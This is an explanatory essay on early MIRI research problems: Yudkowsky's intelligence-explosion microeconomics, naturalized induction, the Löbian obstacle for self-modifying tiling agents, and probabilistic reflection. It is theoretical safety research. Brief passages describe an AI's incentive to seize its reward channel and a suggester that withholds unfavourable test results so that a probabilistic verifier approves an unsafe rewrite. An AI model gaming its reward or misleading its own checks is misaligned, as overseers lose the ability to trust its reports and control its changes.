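Yudkowsky started from an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky asked how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and whether it can keep using those gains to improve itself further.

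He introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

The same threshold applies in an invented example where an AI starts with an ability of 100 points and gains 10 in its first month of work on itself. Let k be the ratio of each month's gain to the previous month's.

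- If k is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. They never add up to more than 20, so the AI levels off just below 120.
- If k is 1, it gains 10 points every month and has 300 after 20 months.
- If k is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on. It has about 360 points after 10 months and about 1,970 after 20.

These figures are only illustrative and leave out how long each round takes. If a round took a year, the last AI would need 20 years to reach 1,970.

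Fermi's reactor shows how much this timing matters. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level grew so slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The late neutrons correspond to AI improvements that require a new chip factory. An AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on other computers, much sooner. Yudkowsky used the reactor to explain the question and said he wasn't arguing from the analogy.

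Yudkowsky described three positions. On the "fizzle" view, returns grow only with the logarithm of the investment. With base-10 logarithms, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets 3 units of improvement. If it adds those 3 to its investment, it gets 3.0013, and further rounds hardly change the figure. On the "combustion" view, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part. The economy might come to double in between a month and a year, which would still give people some chance to react. On the "explosion" view, which Yudkowsky held, one AI improves itself far faster than anyone can respond. He argued that people have invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents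 of brain size and neuron speed.

### The evidence and the questions it might answer

Yudkowsky listed facts that any theory of these returns should fit, and some of them seem to support opposite conclusions. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power raises its rating by about the same amount, which looks like the fizzle. But Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Better methods had therefore raised the rating by about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power.

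His main evidence for an explosion came from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and he took this as a sign that each gain in intelligence was not much harder than the last. He also thought that brains grew because extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, probably as evolution improved the wiring. He found less support in science. Although the number of papers doubles about every 27 years, he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

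He thought researchers should look for the causes behind all of these trends rather than pick one and assume that AI would follow it. He had once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computing power kept rising at the same rate after computers had become far more powerful than brains. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers then ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months in total. Yudkowsky didn't believe that figure, but he expected faster engineers to make faster progress.

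A LessWrong reader pointed out that computers already did much of chip design without causing such a spiral, because people still did the rest and set the pace. Even without people, manufacturers would have to build factories, which cost more with each generation of chips. This is a good objection to the calculation, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's larger argument, since an AI might gain a lot from better software before it needed new chips. Yudkowsky wanted to find out, among other things, how much it could gain that way.

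He proposed to proceed in three steps:

1. Turn each person's position into growth curves, and state which historical facts would rule each curve out.
2. Put the positions into a common model, so that people can see exactly where they disagree.
3. Work out how probable each outcome is, given all the evidence.

An economist could have attempted part of the first step as a modest project. Yudkowsky thought the whole programme would take at least a PhD thesis and expected it to answer a handful of yes-or-no questions at best. He most wanted to know whether an AI less intelligent than people could set off an intelligence explosion, how fast an AI would be improving when it reached human level, and whether its early growth would be smooth or jerky. The answers would affect how early people should worry and whether they would have time to react. He also left open whether one AI would pull ahead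 of the rest or many would advance together by trading data.

Yudkowsky did not expect the method to predict when any of this would happen. He and Shulman had both thought about the date at length, and his median estimate was 45 years earlier than Shulman's.

### Readers' objections

Several LessWrong readers couldn't tell who the report was for. One wrote that most of it read like a blog post, which might put off newcomers who expected ordinary research from an official-looking document. Another gave up after the first few paragraphs. The opening sentence explained how Good had anglicised his name, and the introduction mentioned the institute's shortage of money. Yudkowsky moved the biography to a footnote and removed the remark about funding.

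Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up the problem, so the complaint was serious. A reader who liked the report thought a competent technical writer could turn it into a publishable paper within a week. The comments also led to better mathematics. The first version of the fizzle argument added log(w), log(log(w)) and so on, where w is the work invested. If w is 1,000, the first three terms are 3, 0.48 and −0.32, and the next is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. The September version has the working formula used above.

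One of the more substantial objections was that Yudkowsky had neglected computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In his explosion scenario, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. The reader thought the AI might get stuck on protein folding, believing it to be NP-complete and therefore NP-hard, like exact Bayesian calculation.

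Others replied that such results concern the hardest cases, and that proteins in cells do fold. Evolution also improves proteins through small mutations, which couldn't work if every small change had an unpredictable effect. But evolution keeps only the proteins that fold, and an AI that designed new ones might run into harder cases. In 2020 the program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements, so the replies were right about a large class of cases. The objection still applies to self-improvement. Nobody knew whether finding a better AI design was usually easy, and Yudkowsky tried to answer this from history rather than complexity theory.

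### A forecasting problem

Solving this problem would not show how to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky deliberately kept the two questions separate, hoping that people could study growth rates without "expertise in Friendly AI or international politics".

The forecast has some bearing on design. Yudkowsky noted that a careful project might require its AI to prove each change to itself correct, putting the project at a disadvantage to less careful competitors. But he was already planning for fast growth, and admitted that a model confirming this would not change his plans. The research would have been more useful to people who were undecided, or if it had shown he was wrong.

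Judged by the four tests, the problem has a first step and an argued, though indirect, link to friendliness. It lacks a precise statement, since Yudkowsky left even the definition of "cognitive reinvestment" as part of the problem. A solution would also be hard to recognise. Yudkowsky observed that macroeconomists still argue about basic policy after decades of building formal models.

### Naturalized induction

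The institute's second numbered report, on self-modifying agents, followed in June 2013. Yudkowsky still had problems to write up that October, and he suggested drafting them on Facebook first, according to Open Philanthropy. The institute then tried this method on what Muehlhauser had called the non-Cartesian version of Solomonoff induction. Yudkowsky posted his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions for several hours. Rob Bensinger, a writer working with the institute, turned this material into LessWrong posts, and others criticised the drafts. The aim was to use as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible.

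The posts, which began in December 2013, were part of the open-problems project. Bensinger introduced the subject, now called "naturalized induction", as "an open problem in Friendly Artificial Intelligence", or OPFAI. In January 2014 he created a wiki entry for it, which he labelled a "new OPFAI article". In that entry, Kollin, Bensinger and colleagues (2014) ask for a method of reasoning that lets the reasoner treat itself as part of the world it reasons about.

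AIXI does not do this, as the anvil example showed. Bensinger called AIXI's kind of reasoning Cartesian, after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

He explained what was missing with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees a series of cyan, yellow and magenta patches. Cai believes that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the patches show its four neighbours. Two theories fit everything it has seen:

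- Each colour always stands for the same shade, but the tiles change according to complicated laws.
- The laws are simple, with neighbouring grey and white tiles swapping shades, but Cai sees a grey tile to its north as if it were black.

The theories predict different colours next, so Cai has to judge both what the world is like and how its experiences relate to it. Bensinger called a theory of this relation a "bridge hypothesis". An agent that accepted bridges of any complexity could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complicated experience. If it accepted only very simple bridges, it would conclude that the world is made of things just like its own experiences. A realistic agent also needs a bridge to its own hardware to work out how damage to that hardware would affect it.

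One reader thought AIXI could learn this by experiment. If it ran on a laptop, it could tamper with the laptop slightly and notice that its experiences changed. That might teach it to avoid minor damage, but it couldn't destroy the laptop and then learn from the result.

The user cousin_it argued that an agent following updateless decision theory needs no explicit bridges. The agent knows its own program and tries to prove statements of the form "if this program responds to its inputs in way X, the world turns out like Y". In searching for proofs, it would discover which objects in its model of the world behave like the program, and so find its own hardware. The proposal relies on the agent being able to prove such statements about a very complicated world.

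Another reader asked about a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who modified AIXI so that the environment can change the agent. Yudkowsky still considered their model basically Cartesian because it keeps the agent and the environment distinct. Naturalized induction therefore already had a technical literature, and a mathematician could start by trying to improve on that paper or by making Cai's problem precise.

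### What the series left out

By the spring of 2014, the series had covered two of the five problems that Muehlhauser named in June 2012.

| Problem in the 2012 proposal | What the series contained |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction based on second-order logic | Preparatory posts on logic, but no full statement of the problem |
| Non-Cartesian Solomonoff induction | Bensinger's posts on naturalized induction |
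| Utility functions from realistic models of human decisions | Nothing |
| Formal value extrapolation | Nothing |
| Microeconomic models of self-improving systems | *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* |

The second report's problem, how an AI can trust the successors it builds, was not among the five. The gap on second-order logic mattered less than it appears to from the table, because Wei Dai had already described the main difficulty in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. After several years, though, he had made little progress on it.

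The two problems with nothing listed beside them concern human values. Outside the series, Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson wrote about ideal advisor theories, which are philosophical theories related to CEV. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky wrote that it should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice" to give an AI the complicated information in human preferences and then idealise it, but he did not suggest how a researcher might begin.

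## Self-modifying agents and the Löbian obstacle, 2013

The second report addressed how an AI could, given Löb's theorem, replace itself with a better version that accepts as much mathematics as the original. Yudkowsky had put this question first in his 2011 talk. Benja Fallenstein, an outsider who studied mathematical models of human and animal behaviour at Bristol University, had already tried a simplified version of the problem in August 2012 in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. She knew one trick for such problems and was surprised that it seemed to work. Her proof contained a mistake, and she posted a simpler one the next day.

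In June 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a much longer treatment, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The obstacle may well be the difficulty they had formalised in the summer of 2009 but not described publicly. They had refined the work at two of the institute's workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. In his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky described the report as an early draft of about 20,000 words for mathematicians and warned that it might contain errors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites it as an early draft.

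### Why an AI might need proof

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the goals have a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, but only about a 37% chance of surviving a million (0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37), and practically no chance of surviving a billion. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the risk at each one can be at most about one in 100 billion, the figure Fallenstein gave Muehlhauser in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013).

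Nobody could establish such a low risk by testing. To be 95% sure that something fails less than once in 100 billion times, you need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the AI will face later. Fallenstein pointed out that you can't simulate what an AI will do once it is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system unless you already have the same resources.

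A proof is as reliable as its axioms. Every proof the AI uses relies on the same axioms, so if there is a 1% chance that they are false, the AI takes that risk once, whether it rewrites itself ten times or a billion. Hardware can still fail, for instance when a cosmic ray hits a transistor. Fallenstein proposed proving how a program behaves on an ideal computer, then using error correction to make a real computer behave almost exactly like it.

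Yudkowsky wanted something like proof for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that interprets the AI's goals. He wanted this at least while the AI was still rewriting itself inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

### An agent that acts only on proof

The report is about tiling agents. A tiling agent follows a decision rule by which it approves building successors that use the same rule and have the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

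The simplest such agent reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. T must include the usual axioms of arithmetic. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves its goal. For example, an agent that runs a nuclear reactor with the goal of keeping the temperature below 300 °C moves a control rod only after proving that the temperature will stay below that limit.

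Now suppose the agent could hand over the reactor to a faster program with the same goal, the same rule and the same system T. Handing over is an action, so the agent has to prove that it will keep the reactor cool. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action keeps the reactor cool.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will keep the reactor cool.

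The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code, and the third line follows from the other two. But the agent also has to prove the second line in T, which it can't do.

The agent could do without the second line if it worked out every action the successor would take and proved each one safe. But then it would have done all the successor's thinking, and there would be no point in building a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In the same way, you can be sure that Deep Blue will beat you at chess without being able to predict its moves.

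### Löb's theorem

Since Kurt Gödel's work of 1931, logicians have known how to give every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers can also express a fact about proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical statement that T proves φ. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what happens with a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered in 1955 that T proves every such sentence, as Bailitis, Kirst and Forster recount in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (2025). The usual form of his theorem is slightly more general:

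If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T proves φ anyway. The argument uses a sentence L, built so that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then one can reason in T:

1. Suppose T proves L. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, T also proves □L → φ.
2. A computer can check a proof of L, and T can express that check as a calculation. So T also proves □L.
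3. From □L → φ and □L, T proves φ. This establishes □L → □φ.
4. By assumption □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can therefore prove □L as well, and with the fourth line it proves φ.

To use the second line of the reactor argument in general, the agent needs □φ → φ for every statement φ, including false ones such as 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, if a programmer added "whatever T proves is true" to T as an axiom, the agent could prove that any action keeps the reactor cool, including pulling out all the control rods.

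### A tower of systems that runs out

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ have all the axioms of T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Each system proves the soundness only of those below it, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 rewrites the current agent uses T₀, and it can't approve another successor in this way. Adding a further system above the whole infinite tower doesn't help, because an agent that used it would still have to choose a particular level for its successor, say the millionth, and the countdown would start from there.

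Designers could allow for more rewrites by starting a billion levels up, but each successor would still be able to prove less mathematics than its parent. In the well-known hydra game, for example, Hercules cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule, and he always wins eventually, whatever order he cuts them in. T₀ can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove it for all heights because its axioms imply that what T₀ proves is true. An AI that descended the tower to improve itself would instead lose the ability to prove general results of this kind at every step.

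### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which the chain of successors never has to end. One inverts the tower, so that each system Sₙ has axioms to the effect that whatever the next system, Sₙ₊₁, proves is true. An agent can therefore always approve a successor one level up.

In its plain form, this tower is inconsistent. The levels all have the same form, so raising every index by one turns any proof in S₀ into a proof in S₁. S₀ can therefore prove that S₁ proves everything S₀ does, and its axioms state that S₁ is sound. It follows that S₀ proves its own soundness, which by Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent.

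The repair adds a condition to the axioms, so that Sₙ guarantees what Sₙ₊₁ proves only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent can check this condition for any particular n by calculation. To raise every index at once, it would need to prove the condition for all n, which amounts to proving that ZF is consistent. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove that, so the collapse doesn't happen.

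However, S₀ can still prove that if the condition held for every n, S₀ would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that ZF contains a contradiction. Nearly all mathematicians believe this is false. An agent that accepted it would bet on it at any odds, and might waste a great deal of computing power looking for the contradiction. In 2001 Yudkowsky had ruled out designs that depend on an AI's false beliefs, and this system depends on one to stay consistent.

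The other construction, parametric polymorphism, was Fallenstein's idea. Every agent in the chain uses the same system, which contains a symbol κ for some whole number without any axiom to fix which number it is. The new axioms have the form:

If κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

These axioms are safe to add. When κ is 0, they hold trivially because their condition, κ > 0, is false. So everything the system proves is true when κ is 0, which makes the axioms true when κ is 1. The same argument extends to 2, 3 and so on, so κ can be as large as we like.

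Suppose each agent acts only after proving that the reactor will stay cool for the next κ steps. The successor's proofs cover κ steps, but the parent can infer only that the reactor will stay cool for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The handover takes one step, which the parent can check directly, so the total is 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps, as the parent's rule requires. Every later agent can repeat the argument.

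No successor loses any mathematics this way, but it is hard to say what the agent believes. It can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it can't prove that its promise to keep the reactor cool covers any time at all. Only someone outside the system can see that κ may be arbitrarily large. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* noted that such agents expect the chain of successors to end, since some agent number n should discover that κ is not greater than n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both constructions to show that the obstacle was not absolute, not as good ways for an AI to think.

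The mathematician Nik Weaver soon took another route in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), extending arithmetic with a predicate for what one may legitimately assert. In his system, an agent can rely on the system's own proofs enough to handle many cases where it must judge whether someone has licensed a particular action. Building a successor is harder, because the first agent must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggested limiting the successor to searching for proofs and leaving everything else to the original agent. For an AI that edits its own code, this could mean placing some of the code off limits. The proposal is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, and it avoids the hardest part of the problem by giving up the kind of successor Yudkowsky wanted.

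### Probabilities and limited computing power

A real agent can rarely prove that an action will achieve its goal, because it doesn't know enough about the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their agents to environments that follow fixed laws but are partly unknown. For environments that involve chance, they had only what they called "a very crude extension".

Part of the difficulty is that new information can change a probability but can't invalidate a proof. This matters for a design that divides an agent into a suggester, which can look for plans by any method, and a verifier, which only checks the suggester's proofs. The verifier doesn't need any facts the suggester left out, because they can't make a valid proof invalid.

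A verifier that relies on probabilities can be misled by a true report if the suggester leaves out unfavourable evidence. Suppose a proposed rewrite has a 50% chance of being safe, and that a safe rewrite passes a certain test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the suggester reports one pass, the probability that the rewrite is safe rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. But if the rewrite also failed an independent run of the same test, the probability is only (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 30%. A verifier that receives only the favourable result will approve a rewrite that is probably unsafe.

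It was also unclear how far Löb's theorem matters to an agent that uses probabilities. Fallenstein thought the difficulty was unlikely to disappear by itself, because similar arguments about self-reference apply to simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't stop agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents would tile. Researchers at the institute's workshops had found a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but nobody knew how to build an agent that used it. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

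A separate problem is that an agent with limited computing power can't examine every plan, so it can't be sure of choosing the best one. It could accept any plan that meets a set threshold, but then it might settle for a plan worth 10 points when another minute's thought would have found one worth 1,000. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, had proposed a "Gödel machine" that rewrites itself when it can prove that this is better than carrying on with its current program. Yudkowsky considered this criterion underspecified. Any rule that compares a plan with a fallback could also let almost any plan pass if the fallback is bad.

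One LessWrong reader thought Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were wrong to treat maximisation as hopeless. The reader argued that poker players can't see all the cards but still maximise their expected winnings given what they know, and that an agent with limited time could likewise maximise expected utility given what it has had time to compute. This is a sensible way to describe the aim, but it depends on a theory of logical uncertainty, which nobody had.

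### Other ways to keep the risk low

Several readers questioned the case for proof. Jonah Sinick, formerly of GiveWell, pointed out that the risk at each rewrite need not be tiny if it falls fast enough. If the chances of failure are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total is only about 1.1%, however many rewrites follow. A more capable AI might well make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to show that the risk falls that fast. The AI would also make its earliest changes when it was least able to check them.

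Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning at Stanford, would have turned to a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. Fallenstein worked out how this might help. The AI would have a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it can't recover, and could make only changes that don't lower the expected score. If the score starts at 0.99, its expected value must stay at or above 0.99. No score can exceed 1, so the probability of a score above 0 must be at least 99%, no matter how many changes the AI makes. An individual change may carry some risk if a likely improvement balances it.

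Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't explain how to find changes that meet the condition. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can be valuable. This one, for instance, suggests letting an AI take a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. Yudkowsky couldn't see where the statistical guarantees would come from, since test results may stop applying as soon as the AI's situation changes. Neither side had a working method for a realistic AI, so it was reasonable to pursue both approaches.

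Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein about someone who feels that, given plenty of time to think, he could modify his own mind repeatedly without losing his values. She thought this person would be underestimating the task. People may give up a religion or a political cause, but their brains keep the same basic design. An AI might change its design far more than evolution has changed the human brain in five million years. She could imagine a person succeeding, but only by proving theorems about each change and having a computer check the proofs.

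### Real AI systems and the chess analogy

Muehlhauser also raised the most obvious objection with Fallenstein, that real AI systems don't make decisions by proving theorems. Systems based on logic were generally far less capable than those that learn from data, and formal verification took so much work that engineers used it only for small, critical parts of a program. Fallenstein agreed that a Friendly AI would not use logic to reason about chairs, but she expected it to prove theorems about all of its own components. These theorems would often be modest, such as that an image-processing routine always finishes within a certain number of steps. She thought a future AI would find such proofs much easier than people do, partly because its designers could build it to think in a form close to formal proof.

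That reply assumes that designers will choose such a form. In their October 2013 conversation with Open Philanthropy, the institute's participants conceded that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". They thought this was very different from what one would build with safety in mind from the start. If so, tiling research was mainly for a project with enough time, or enough of a lead, to choose the safer design. In later comments published by Open Philanthropy, the institute said that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do.

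Yudkowsky admitted that the report was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and defended it with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the moves don't follow from one another in a fixed way, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could, in principle, play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. No real computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. *Mechanical Turk (example)* argues that someone who knows a solution requiring unlimited computing power may still be 47 years from a practical one, but that anyone who can't describe a perfect player even with unlimited computing power is confused about what playing chess involves and has no hope of building a player with limited computing power. Yudkowsky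 thought the same was true of AIs that rewrite themselves.

The analogy is a good defence of studying idealised agents in general, but it is less convincing for this particular agent. Shannon also described a practical program that would search a few moves ahead and then estimate who was winning, and Deep Blue worked on the same basic plan. The ideal player and the real one had a lot in common. In 2013 nobody knew whether a real self-improving AI would have that much in common with an agent that acts only on proof, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he couldn't be certain the analogy held.

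He also had an argument that didn't depend on any resemblance. AIXI had been useful partly because it let him state exactly what was wrong with it, including the anvil problem and the incentive to seize the reward channel. He hoped the tiling agents would be useful in the same way, and said a list of five important properties they lacked would fully justify the effort. The example of the suggester and the verifier supports him, because it would have been hard to notice that a proof-based agent's method of checking fails with probabilities before anyone had written down such an agent.

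Steinhardt doubted that self-modification deserved separate treatment, since almost any program that learns is modifying itself. Another commenter thought these agents were distinctive because they reason about their own future behaviour. An agent that gathers information before deciding, for example, has to believe that its later self will use the information well. A later LessWrong post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, points out that the argument against trusting a successor also applies to an agent's trust in itself. This makes the obstacle relevant to more kinds of AI. It also suggests that the standard of proof may be too high, since people make plans every day without proving that their future reasoning will be sound.

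### The problem under the four tests

Of the problems in the series up to then, this one comes closest to passing all four tests. It is stated precisely, at least for agents that work by proof. The task is to find a formal system and a decision rule that let an agent approve successors using the same system, without losing strength at each step. Outsiders could take a first step, as Fallenstein had shown before the report appeared and Weaver showed six months later. One LessWrong reader had suspected the institute of stalling, "spending its funds on the full-time development of Harry Potter fanfiction", a reference to a novel Yudkowsky was publishing online. The reader now said the technical work was impressive.

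It is less clear whether people could recognise a solution. Any competent logician can check that the tower with the ZF condition is consistent and lets agents tile, but nobody wanted an AI that believes set theory is contradictory. The formal requirements therefore left out part of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for, and they had to judge by intuition which drawbacks were acceptable. For agents that reason with probabilities and have limited computing power, finding the right requirements was still part of the problem.

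The link to Friendly AI is explicit but assumes that the AI will go through many deep changes to its own design, that nobody can make those changes safe enough by other means, and that its builders will choose a design in which something like proof is possible. Steinhardt expected researchers to solve most of these problems anyway, as a side effect of more basic work on AI. Yudkowsky allowed for that possibility and wrote that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem brought anyone closer to a Friendly AI, but that having a crisp difficulty to work on was rare and valuable in itself.

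## Workshop results on probabilistic truth and cooperation between programs, 2012–2014

Yudkowsky took a draft of the tiling report to a workshop in April 2013 and rewrote much of it because of the progress participants made there, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The institute had started holding such workshops in November 2012, and they became its main way of presenting stated problems to outside mathematicians.

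### Who came to the workshops

The first workshop, held as an experiment from 11 to 18 November 2012, had four participants, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Barasz. Christiano arrived with an idea about probability and truth, and the group spent the week proving that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that seemed to work.

In April 2013 the institute held a three-week workshop, trying as many problems with as many people as it could to find out quickly which problems were tractable and who was good at them. Twelve people attended, five of them for all three weeks. Four one-week workshops followed that year, with 8 to 13 participants each. All five workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems, so mathematicians could begin without having read years of LessWrong posts.

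Thirty-five researchers took part in workshops in 2013. Fifteen had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics, and three held faculty positions. The institute received 227 serious applications in the second half of the year. Twenty-three of these applicants attended a workshop that year, and about half of them had little or no earlier contact with the institute.

Nate Soares, a Google employee, did more than most newcomers. He studied textbooks from a course list the institute had put online, attended the December workshop and wrote one of its seven short reports. A year later he and Fallenstein, who had also started as an outsider, wrote the institute's technical agenda.

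Some of the results were negative. The main result of the July workshop concerned a reasoner's confidence in statements about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but computers have checked a huge number of cases. If it is true, a reasoner's confidence in it should ideally approach 100% as the reasoner checks more cases. MIRI's *Research Workshops* reports that a method that achieves this for every true statement about all numbers can drive the probability of some other true statements to zero. These have a more complex form, such as "for every number, there is a larger one with a certain property".

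The workshops showed that other people could solve the institute's problems once somebody had stated them. It was less clear that other people could choose the problems, because Yudkowsky took part in every workshop and Muehlhauser thought that finding problems relevant to Friendly AI took several years of specialisation.

### Tarski's theorem and a probability in place of truth

Christiano's idea concerned Tarski's theorem, which had already counted against a Solomonoff induction based on second-order logic. It states that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose it could, with a predicate True that satisfies

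True('φ') ⇔ φ

for every sentence φ, where 'φ' is the code number of φ. One can then construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not true". The system would prove that G is true if and only if it isn't, which is a contradiction.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes two standard responses. One is to discuss the truth of a language only in a stronger language, which needs a still stronger one for its own truth, and so on. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, but this also leaves many harmless sentences undefined, and the language cannot express which ones they are.

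Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz took another approach in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They gave every sentence a probability and added a symbol P to the language so that sentences could refer to these probabilities. The probabilities have to be coherent, meaning that the axioms of the underlying theory get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

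The system cannot also give probability 1 to every exact truth about its own probabilities. Suppose it did, and let G be the sentence "P('G') is less than 0.3". G's probability could not be below 0.3, because the system would then give probability 1 to that fact, which is G itself. It could not be 0.3 or more either, because the system would then give probability 1 to G being false, and so probability 0 to G.

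The paper therefore asks for slightly less. Its reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The system must be certain that a sentence's probability lies in every open interval containing it, but need not be certain of the exact value. If G had a probability of 0.2, the system would be certain that the value lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and so certain of G. If G had a probability of 0.4, the system would be certain that G is false. Any value other than 0.3 leads to a contradiction of this kind, so G's probability must be exactly 0.3. The system is then certain that P('G') lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and in every narrower open interval around 0.3, but it assigns only a 30% probability to the value being very slightly below 0.3.

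"A tiny bit" here means less than any positive fraction. Such an amount can exist for the same reason that the axioms of arithmetic also hold for collections with extra, infinitely large numbers.

The authors could not make the principle work in both directions. If the 0.3 in G is changed to 1, G means "P('G') is less than 1", and the principle forces G's probability to be exactly 1. The system is therefore certain of a false sentence, though the error is infinitesimal. If the principle also held in reverse, certainty about G would imply that P('G') really was below 1, and the contradiction would return. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, which Soares posted shortly before the December workshop, quotes the authors' conclusion that Tarski's obstacle arises, in a way, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision.

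### The fixed-point argument

The authors still had to show that probabilities of this kind exist for all sentences at once. Their argument is easiest to follow for the single sentence G with the threshold 0.3. It starts with a candidate value p for G's probability. The next step is to find what probability a system would give G if it were certain that G's probability lies in every interval containing p.

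- If p is below 0.3, the system is certain of G, so the answer is 1.
- If p is above 0.3, the system is certain that G is false, so the answer is 0.
- If p is exactly 0.3, the intervals don't settle which side of 0.3 the value is on, so every answer from 0 to 1 is allowed.

On a graph, the answers run along the top, drop vertically at 0.3 and continue along the bottom. A consistent system needs a candidate that is among its own answers, so the graph must meet the diagonal. It does so at 0.3, on the vertical stretch. If the system had to have access to the exact value, the only answer at 0.3 would be 0, so the vertical stretch would disappear and the diagonal would pass through the gap without meeting the graph.

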